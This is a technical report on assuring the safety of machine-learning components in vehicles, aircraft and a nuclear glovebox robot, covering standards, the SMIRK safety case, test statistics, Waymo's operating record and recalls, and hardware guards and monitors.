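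*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the starting points that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for writing requirements, including the definition of the input space and the weaknesses that users discover in operation. Engineers must also already know how much error the component may make. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that they have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. It considers this assumption untrue for cars that drive themselves under some conditions.

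The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) approach, called learning assurance, consists of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new inputs. Developers verify the model once after training and again after converting it into the program for the aircraft. The second check deals with the numerical differences found in the helicopter weight estimator. AMLAS has no separate stage for these differences. EASA's first usable guidance covered only Level 1 applications, in which the AI assists a person, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to applications in which people and AI cooperate more closely.

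### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can check

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS to write a safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and published it with the code and 185 GB of data. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a camera network with about 7.5 million parameters decides whether it is a pedestrian. An anomaly detector, also a learned model, rejects objects that look unlike the training data to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a person.

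The operating domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The simulator offered eight human figures, and the developers recorded each in 616 scenarios, or 4,928 in all. To keep the three data sets independent, they used each figure in only one set. The development set therefore had three adults and no children, although the developers' own requirements called for the data to include every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. The network still detected 99.4% of the children within 80 metres in the verification data. Beyond 80 metres, which was outside the range in the requirements, it missed about a quarter of them.

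The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

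Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of runs, whereas the testers used a limit of 3%. The complete component had more than one miss in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement. An assessor could find this by comparing two documents, without opening the code.

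The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

The anomaly detector prevented false detections but caused more missed pedestrians. Across all distances, it added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 (92%) were images of one figure, a road worker. His clothing probably looked unlike anything worn by the three adults in the development data. These misses matter because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once the detector has rejected it. The car still braked in all four of the main simulator tests with the road worker, but four tests are very few.

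Six conditions, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations for the simulator tests. The developers reduced these to 25 scenarios that, in their account, cover every pair of values. They cannot, because six figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of those. Counting the published scenarios gives this result:

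| Figure | Straight towards the car | Diagonally towards | Across the road | Diagonally away | Straight away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, casual clothes | **0** | 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Man, business casual | **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |
| Woman, business clothes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Man, business clothes | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road worker | **0** | 2 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

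Nine of the 30 cells are empty. Some may be empty because the developers chose only scenarios that would end in a collision without braking. But a child running down the middle of the road towards the car would meet that condition. The verification images include children moving towards the car, so the gap is in the braking tests.

SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran straight towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The network had recognised her, but there was too little room to stop. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes used as false targets.

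Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not analysed how their safety case would change if someone did. The simulated scenery hardly varies, so the results give little idea of how often real surroundings would cause false alarms. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and wrote the software in Python, which they would not choose for a real car. Their industrial partners worried about liability, so the project removed much of the record of who had contributed what.

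The safety case is still more useful than many favourable summaries from suppliers, because outsiders can find its mistakes. A later example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a battery. It first separates the parts of the system that ISO 26262 still covers from those that need ISO/PAS 8800, much as the glovebox assessor sorted the controller's software. Such a model usually works from a few electrical measurements, so engineers can define its operating domain far more easily than that of a camera-based model.

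### Records that make training repeatable

Adelard recommends particular care with configuration control, because developers of a learned model change the data and the model many times and must be able to reproduce the final system. If the purchase contract gives assessors access to the records, they can do much of the checking without source code.

| Record | Why it matters | What an assessor can check |
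|---|---|---|
| Data version | One changed label can alter the parameters | Calculate a hash of the data files and compare it with the one in the log |
| Code version | A corrected bug can alter the parameters | Confirm that the log identifies one fixed version of the training code and of each library |
| Random seeds | They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data | Ask for training runs with other seeds and compare the test results |
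| Settings | They control how long and how fast the model learns | Compare the settings file with the log, and read the reasons for each change |
| Hardware | Different processors may add numbers in a different order | Watch the supplier repeat the training on the same type of machine |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image almost certainly changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same data by comparing hashes instead of millions of images.

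If a repeated run gives exactly the same parameters, the log contains everything that determined them. If not, the assessor can compare the outputs of the two models on the same images. Runs with other seeds are often more informative. Suppose five such runs produce models with 9, 12, 14, 15 and 40 failures on the same test. The approved model may be one of the good ones, but the training process is evidently unreliable, and the next update could be as bad as the model with 40 failures.

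According to the training log in Borg and colleagues' paper, they trained the network from scratch, going through the data ten times in batches of eight images, and kept images from the same video sequence together when they split the development data. The network counts an object as a pedestrian above a confidence of 0.448. The log does not include the random seed or the hardware, so repeating the training would probably produce different parameters. The published parameter file makes up for much of this, since assessors can test the original model directly.

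### What the records are worth as evidence

A sceptical assessor could object that all this is still process evidence, and that completing all 34 AMLAS documents, as Borg and colleagues did, does not rule out a dangerous model. Hawkins and colleagues largely accept this, writing that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. In their templates, the arguments about data and learning add confidence, but the verification results have to show that the model meets each requirement.

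But the data records can show differences between models that a coding certificate cannot. The coverage counts of the two glovebox models trained with the same certified code would differ, because one of them would have no images in any of the cells for a hidden wall. Similarly, if the training data for the small network for two arms on a rail contained no example with the second arm ahead of the first, nothing in the data would lead training to correct a wrong sign in v[2], and counting the examples would reveal the gap.

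An assessor can also use the records to gather behavioural evidence. Each empty cell can be the basis for a test, and an assessor who has the verification data can rerun the approved model on it.

The records can't show whether training turned good data into the right behaviour. Borg and colleagues drew up a table that links the model's requirements to requirements on the data, and the trace ends there, as one would expect from Adelard's diagram. Two training runs with different seeds would have the same table, the same coverage count and almost the same log. If only one of the resulting models recognised the wall behind an unfamiliar tool, an assessor would have to run both to find out which.

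## Measuring behaviour by testing and operating history

The most direct way to find out how often a model fails is to run it on inputs like those it will receive in service. Testers with only black-box access can do this too. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, which limits what testing can show even when everything else goes well.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that the glovebox operator wants to claim that the distance network fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A demand here is one approach of a tool to the wall, and the network fails if it overestimates the distance by more than 20 mm on two images in a row. If the true probability of failure were p, the chance of n approaches without a failure would be

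(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance shrinks as n grows, so a long run of successes makes a failure probability of p or more hard to believe. Testers choose a confidence level C and continue until the chance has fallen to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻³ and C = 95%, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, or 2,995 tests after rounding up.

| Claimed limit on failures per demand | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
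|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A claim ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, while going from 95% to 99% confidence needs only about 50% more. The 95% means that a model with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ would pass the tests by chance one time in 20, not that the model has a 95% probability of being good.

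A good model can also fail such a test by chance. If the network's true failure rate is one in 10,000 approaches, a tenth of the claimed rate, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. A supplier who expects to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a model far better than the claim.

### What one failure does

Testers can plan for a failure in advance. To allow one, they need the chance of at most one failure to be no more than 5%:

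(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 10⁻³, allowing one failure takes 4,742 tests, and allowing two takes 6,294. If the testers planned only 2,995 tests and saw one failure, the results would support a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³.

If testers plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 4,742, the model gets two chances to pass. A model with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ would then pass 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%, although the final report would look the same as one from a test planned for 4,742. An assessor should therefore ask for the dated test plan.

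All of this applies only if nobody repairs the model after the failure, because a repaired model is a different model and its count starts at zero.

### Continuous operation and very low failure rates

The resisting function operates continuously, so a claim for it is in failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and the testers need

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

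For 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence, T is 2.9957 / 10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion hours. One unit running continuously would take about 342,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

Part 7 of IEC 61508 has a table of such figures in Annex D, which is guidance rather than a requirement. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table. The version below gives the figures for 95% confidence, with the hours converted to years.

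| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 342,000 |

These figures are for the strictest end of each band. An operator who only has to get inside the SIL 1 band, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, needs a tenth as many hours, or 300,000. Ten gloveboxes running day and night would take about three and a half years to accumulate them. Even the lowest level therefore takes a long time to demonstrate for a continuously operating function, whereas testers could complete the SIL 1 demands in a few days.

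*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of this limit. Its example is an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

They also examined a shortcut: repairing faults as they appear and predicting future reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. By then the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

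Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test on each input, and that testers must also check whether each answer was right. Even so, the shorter testing time makes testing much more useful for an emergency shutdown system than for a controller that calculates a force 100 times a second.

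Combining two models does not avoid the problem either, because the benefit depends on how often they fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, programs written separately to the same requirements failed together substantially more often than independent failures would. Two networks trained on the same images probably share even more weaknesses. If one failure in ten is common to both, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

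Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that even if engineers achieved an extremely low failure rate, they would not know it until the product had seen a very great deal of use, and that better mathematics would not change this. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest". Daniels and Tudor agree that engineers cannot demonstrate such low failure rates, but conclude that they should rely on formal proof wherever practicable and support it with testing. That advice helps much less with a neural network that interprets camera images, because nobody can write down most of the properties to prove.

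### Conservative Bayesian inference

These calculations use only the test results. In practice the assessor also knows something about how the supplier built the system. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed, combines that knowledge with the results of testing or operation.

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before the tests. Few assessors could justify one. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the conservative method needs only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴". Many distributions fit this statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

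Suppose that the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n tests without a failure, the worst distribution puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻³, the number of tests for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

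| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs fewer than a third of the 2,995 tests. One who starts at 50% needs more tests than the simple formula requires. One who starts at 95% needs none, because they already believed something stronger than the claim.

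If a failure occurs during testing, many more tests are needed. The assessor's statement allows that the good models may have a failure probability of zero, in which case a single failure rules them all out. Analysts therefore add a lower bound, the best failure probability anyone could plausibly achieve. With a lower bound of 10⁻⁵ and θ = 90%, one failure raises the number of tests from 830 to about 5,400, more than the 4,742 in the simple calculation.

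*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found the same effect on a much larger scale. It considered the claim that driverless cars cause deaths at a rate 20% below human drivers' 2013 rate. The classical method required 4.97 billion miles, over which cars that only just met the claim would cause about 43 deaths. With 43 deaths observed, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. The paper argues that requiring the extra miles serves public safety, because the priors used in other methods can contain hidden optimistic assumptions.

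For a learned model, θ is hard to justify. A certificate for the inference code gives almost no support for it. Good data records and proofs about parts of the input range are better grounds, but nobody has measured how often models with such records have a failure probability below 10⁻⁴. An assessor who sets θ at 90% needs 2,165 fewer tests, but the 90% rests on judgement. The method's main merit is that it makes this judgement explicit, so others can challenge it.

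### Tests that match real use

A count of tests supports a claim about service only if testers draw the inputs from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation is as common in the tests as in real use. Suppose a tool partly hides the wall on 10% of real approaches but 1% of test approaches. The network fails on 2% of approaches where the wall is partly hidden and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability in service is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, twice the claimed limit. In the tests it is 0.0002, so the network has a 55% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

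The team that collects AMLAS verification data looks for cases that make the model fail, so testers cannot read the model's failure rate in service directly from the results. They can estimate it only if they know how often each condition occurs in service and weight the results accordingly.

The profile can also change after the tests. The sandbox participants said that changes in lighting and temperature, and the ageing of motors, could affect a model's performance. ONR and the Environment Agency report that, for this reason, tests traditionally done at the factory may have to be done on site. Operators may also change their behaviour. In the glovebox, people who learn that the controls will stop them may approach the wall faster than anyone did in the tests.

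### Independent tests

The formula also requires every test to have the same chance of failing, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Daniels and Tudor think this is usually untrue of software, because most programs have memory. Their example is a program with a counter that cannot go above 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Under the formula, those successes would have supported a claim, at 95% confidence, that the chance of failure on each run was no more than about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

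They accept that the requirement might hold for a simple interlock without memory. A network with fixed parameters has the same advantage, since f(x; θ) depends only on the current input, so in this respect it suits statistical testing better than much conventional software. The code around the network may lack this advantage. If that code treats a tool as still present after the network stops detecting it, the result for one image depends on earlier images.

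The more common mistake is to count images as if they were separate tests. At 100 images per second, a 30-second recording contains 3,000 images, apparently enough for a claim of 10⁻³. But they all show the same tool under the same lamp. Suppose instead that 60 approaches supply 50 images each, and that errors within an approach have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of images by

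1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

This leaves the equivalent of 278 independent tests, too few to support even a claim of 10⁻². Counting approaches, and spreading them over different days, tools and operators, is simpler and safer.

### Judging each output

Someone has to decide whether each output was right. If a person needs 30 seconds to check one approach, 46,050 approaches take 384 hours. Mistakes by the checker also weaken the claim. If the checker overlooks half of the failures, a model with a failure probability of 10⁻³ appears to fail with probability 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the testers need 5,990 approaches instead of 2,995.

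More tests will not reveal an error that the checker shares with the model. Someone who labels images by eye may not see the wall behind a large tool and may guess the same wrong distance as the network. Calculating the true distance from the arm's joint positions and the known position of the wall would be better, because it does not rely on the camera. Checking is harder in service, where nobody measures the true distance and a wrong estimate may go unnoticed unless the arm hits something.

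### Retraining

Daniels and Tudor give the usual rule that any change to the software restarts the experiment, unless the supplier can justify keeping the earlier results. A supplier can sometimes justify this after a local repair to conventional code, but not after retraining a model, so one who retrains every month never accumulates more than a month of evidence.

There are still ways to argue for partial credit. If the testers recorded their images, they can run the new model on the same recordings in minutes, so although the count restarts at zero, they can rebuild it quickly. This works only if the developers have learned nothing from those recordings. Recordings also cannot test the whole controller, because in service the force affects how the arm moves and therefore what the camera sees next.

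Another argument compares the old model with the new one. If the old model's estimates never exceed the true distance by more than 18 mm on an approach, and the new model's estimates are always within 2 mm of the old ones, the new model meets the 20 mm limit. So

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

where p(old) is the probability that the old model misses the stricter 18 mm limit, and d is the probability of an approach on which the models differ by more than 2 mm. Suppose that earlier tests put p(old) below 10⁻³ at 97.5% confidence. If the supplier then compares the models on 3,688 recorded approaches and finds no larger difference, d is also below 10⁻³ at 97.5% confidence. Together these give a limit of 2 × 10⁻³ for the new model at 95% confidence. The claim is half as strong, but nobody has had to measure a true distance again, so ordinary recordings from operation will do.

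This argument suits small updates. Developers usually retrain a model to change its outputs, and every approach on which the outputs change needs separate examination. A supplier could instead include the old model's record in the prior confidence θ, but how much it should count is again a matter of judgement.

### Proven in use

A proven-in-use argument applies the same statistics to operating history instead of tests, but the conditions are harder to meet because nobody designed the service as an experiment. Daniels and Tudor require the same software version on the same hardware, an identical operational profile and an effective system for recording faults. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where software carried over from Ariane 4 ran under new conditions, with catastrophic results. The third edition of IEC 61508-7 revises the annex on proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples,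 according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

The sandbox group suggested that a proven-in-use argument could be an option for showing production excellence for the robotic glovebox where the reliability claim is low, because robots with AI components are expensive and may have run for many hours in industry. For example, 500 robots with the same software, each running 6,000 hours a year, would accumulate 3 million hours in a year. With no dangerous failures, that matches the SIL 1 figure in Annex D. But if users notice and report only one failure in five, the supplier needs 15 million hours for the same claim.

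This suggestion is sensible for the motors and the conventional controller. It is much weaker for the learned model, because the group itself recommended that an operator moving a model to a new use should assume the existing training data are no longer adequate, unless someone demonstrates otherwise. A million hours of packing boxes would not test whether the model can judge the distance to a glovebox wall. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the group's view that nobody can yet make a numerical claim about an AI component, since hours of service support a claim only through a numerical estimate. The operator could collect hours that are more relevant by running the model in the glovebox without connecting it to the controls, and comparing its estimates with the measured distances.

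### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the largest published operating record of any safety-critical system that relies on machine learning, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer at 95% confidence was

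2.9957 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years, which made the figure look hopeless at the time.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July.

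| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The published percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate of such crashes is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

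These are Waymo's own figures, although it publishes the underlying data and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, supports the main result. The institute, which US insurers fund, counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies do not publish their mileage.

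The record is not quite enough to answer Kalra and Paddock's question, because Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries and does not give the number of miles driven without a death. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo uses a safety case and an approval process for each release, rather than these miles, to decide whether a new version is safe enough. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, the whole record amounts to about 11 million hours, less than 1/270 of the 3 billion needed for a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

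A system with a low average failure rate can also respond dangerously to a rare situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross. It slowed but drove on. The recall that followed covers 3,791 vehicles, with production dates going back to March 2022, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles. If cars almost never meet a deep flood on a fast road, they could fail every time they do and the failure rate per mile would barely change. Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operating domain but did not correct the model.

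A change in the operating domain can also expose weaknesses. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports a recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so its good results provide little evidence about this risk.

Waymo's school bus recall concerned cars that would stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights had stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, so it was not a fault that only long mileage could uncover. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of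 the way.

Government Technology reports that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release, so none of those miles could have revealed the fault. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event was on 22 September. Waymo later identified 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour, and no collisions. It installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. This is the strongest practical argument for restarting the count after an update, because an excellent record did not carry over to a version that differed in one respect.

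Counting events after the correction is also difficult. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators. Anyone counting only passed buses would record this as the old fault returning, although a person gave the wrong answer.

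Waymo found the August fault quickly because it monitors a large fleet. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation would appear, on average, after a little over three hours among 3,000 cars in continuous use. In ten gloveboxes running day and night, it would take about six weeks to appear. The first sign might be an arm hitting the glovebox wall.

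## Building the safety case when the model cannot carry the claim

The first sign of a fault may be an arm hitting the glovebox wall, so the glovebox has to be safe when that happens. For uses with significant consequences, designers follow the 2023 sandbox group's advice and assume the AI component will fail, so the safety case depends on the parts around it.

UK law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Adelard describes three ways to argue this for a system whose AI component may fail. The operator can show that the system tolerates any output from the component, that other parts stop its failures from causing harm, or that the component removes more serious risks than it adds. In the glovebox, very strong containment would support the first argument and a guard would support the second. The third argument would compare the risk from the arms with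 the radiation dose technicians receive when they process the material by hand.

A harmless component may still not be worth installing. Adelard points out that a random number generator with limited outputs would be just as safe, so the operator also needs evidence that the model performs better than a conventional alternative.

### Containment and a safe state

For autonomous operation, the sandbox group's main engineering change was to replace the glovebox with a containment that withstands any force a faulty arm might exert. ONR and the Environment Agency also report the options of using a weaker arm or a layout in which the arm cannot strike the containment.

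The worst force depends on what the motors can do, not on the speed limit in the software. Take an arm and tool with an effective mass of 10 kg, moving at the normal 0.2 metres per second. Their energy is

½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2 joules.

If the wall stops the tool within 1 mm, the average force is 0.2 joules / 0.001 metres = 200 newtons. But if a fault can drive the motors at 1 metre per second, the energy is 5 joules and the average force is 5,000 newtons, plus any force the motors keep applying. A gearbox that physically limits the speed to 0.2 metres per second would bring the impact force back to 200 newtons. A sharp tool concentrates the force, so the designers should test for punctures as well as dents.

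None of this evidence depends on the trained parameters. Engineers can calculate the forces and check the results by striking a sample wall, which makes the containment the easiest part of the case to defend. However, containment is expensive and does not prevent harm inside the box, such as a dropped container.

The group also wanted the system to enter a safe state automatically when the AI fails, and to leave the operator enough time to make an informed decision. Cutting the power is not always safe, because an arm without power may drop what it is holding. The arm therefore needs brakes that engage when the power goes off and a gripper that stays closed. The designers have to check that the arm can stop safely at every step of the task, since a stop that is safe over an empty tray may be unsafe over a heater.

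### A guard without software

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) sets out a case of this kind for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear storage pond. The robot navigates with a learned image classifier, for which Anderson and Dennis thought nobody could yet make a reliability claim. They guard against collisions with "cat's whiskers" around the robot. When a whisker touches something, a microswitch opens a safety relay and cuts power to the propellers. Because this guard is simple, engineers can predict what it will do and estimate how often it will fail.

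Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use this design now. However, the robot can only stop, whereas a more sophisticated one might steer around the obstacle. They also outline another design, which combines a conventional collision sensor with a controller that follows explicit rules and that tools can check by exploring its possible states. This design would allow evasive action, but the programming languages and tools it needs were not ready.

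The hazard in their example is less severe than that of a glovebox. They put the dose from a collision below 2 millisieverts and think the same approach would work for doses up to 20 millisieverts. A leak of highly radioactive material could be worse. If so, a relay circuit should probably have a second barrier behind it.

Whiskers on a glovebox tool would get in the way, so the guard would more likely use its own position sensors on the joints. When the tool comes within 25 mm of the wall, a relay cuts the power and the brakes engage. At 200 mm per second, the arm moves 4 mm while the relay reacts and another 15 mm while it stops, which leaves a margin of 6 mm. At 1 metre per second, it moves 20 mm while the relay reacts and another 375 mm while it stops, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A guard that checks only distance would therefore not stop the arm in time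 during the very fault that makes the guard necessary. Either the guard or the gearbox must limit speed too.

### Adelard's monitors and their limits

Adelard's 2026 architecture surrounds the AI component with up to three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example in the glovebox | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether inputs and surroundings are within the operating domain | A light meter stops the arm if the lamp dims | Simple limits cannot describe most unusual images |
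| Health | The model's internal state | A low confidence score triggers a warning | The score comes from the model it is meant to check |
| Behaviour | The outputs and their effects | The arm stops 25 mm from the wall | It covers only the hazards that someone has defined |

Adelard recommends an operating envelope that lies inside two larger regions, one where the system is safe and one where the supplier knows the model works well. The safe region is fairly easy to define for an arm near a wall, but it is much harder to map where a learned model works well.

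Environment monitors can be simple if the designers change the surroundings instead of analysing the images. Extra lamps and a light meter are easier to justify than a program that decides whether a picture is too dark. Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and SMIRK's detector, which rejected a road worker, shows why. Adelard also warns engineers not to use a confidence score as a probability in a reliability calculation.

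Even a well-built guard may stop the arm when nothing is wrong. If the work takes a tool within 25 mm of the wall twice a day, the guard will trip more than 700 times a year although the model has made no mistake. Anderson and Dennis note that frequent demands wear out the components and encourage operators to ignore or disable the guard. A smaller stopping zone would cause fewer needless trips, but the 6 mm margin leaves little room to shrink it. Moving the work away from the wall would be better.

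The guard may also share a weakness with the model. The glovebox model takes in joint positions as well as images, so a guard that reads the same joint sensors can fail at the same time. If 5% of the model's dangerous errors come from sensor faults that also mislead the guard, the guard will miss at least 5% of its demands, fifty times as many as a guard that fails once in 1,000. A second set of sensors would reduce these shared failures, which better relays cannot do.

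Finally, some hazards do not trigger the guard. A resisting force that switches rapidly on and off could shake a container out of the gripper in the middle of the box, and a distance guard would not react. The sandbox group suggested looking for unintended consequences such as more dust or waste. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, separates failures that conventional monitors can easily detect from those that look plausible and may go unnoticed for some time. It gives undetectable failures a higher risk rating where a component affects a safety function.

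Operators cannot fill these gaps in real time. An arm moving at 200 mm per second travels the last 60 mm to the wall in 0.3 seconds, too quickly for a person to notice the error and press a button.

### How reliable the guard has to be

The guard's reliability target depends on how often it must stop the arm because of the model. This example assumes that the operator can tolerate one breach of the glovebox in 10,000 years (10⁻⁴ a year) and that a breach occurs every time the guard fails to stop the arm.

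If the model may call on the guard many times a year, a broken guard will soon meet a demand. The breach rate is then almost the same as the guard's own rate of dangerous failure, which must not exceed

10⁻⁴ / 8,760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This is in the SIL 3 band, close to its strict end. A guard that only just qualified for SIL 3, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, would allow almost nine times the acceptable number of breaches, so the operator has to specify the rate as well as the level.

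A supplier might object that the model is good and will call on the guard only 0.1 times a year. The calculation becomes

0.1 demands a year × 0.001 failures per demand = 10⁻⁴ a year.

A guard that fails once in 1,000 demands now seems enough, and it is much cheaper. But the 0.1 is a claim about the model's reliability, which contradicts treating the model as certain to fail.

The next table shows what happens if the 0.1 is wrong. One guard has hidden hardware faults, which occur once in 500 years on average and are discovered at a yearly test or at the first accident. The other is in working order but cannot handle one situation in 1,000, such as a tool longer than its designers expected. Both fail on about one demand in 1,000 when demands are rare.

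| Demands a year | Breaches a year, hidden hardware faults | Breaches a year, unsuitable for one situation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 |

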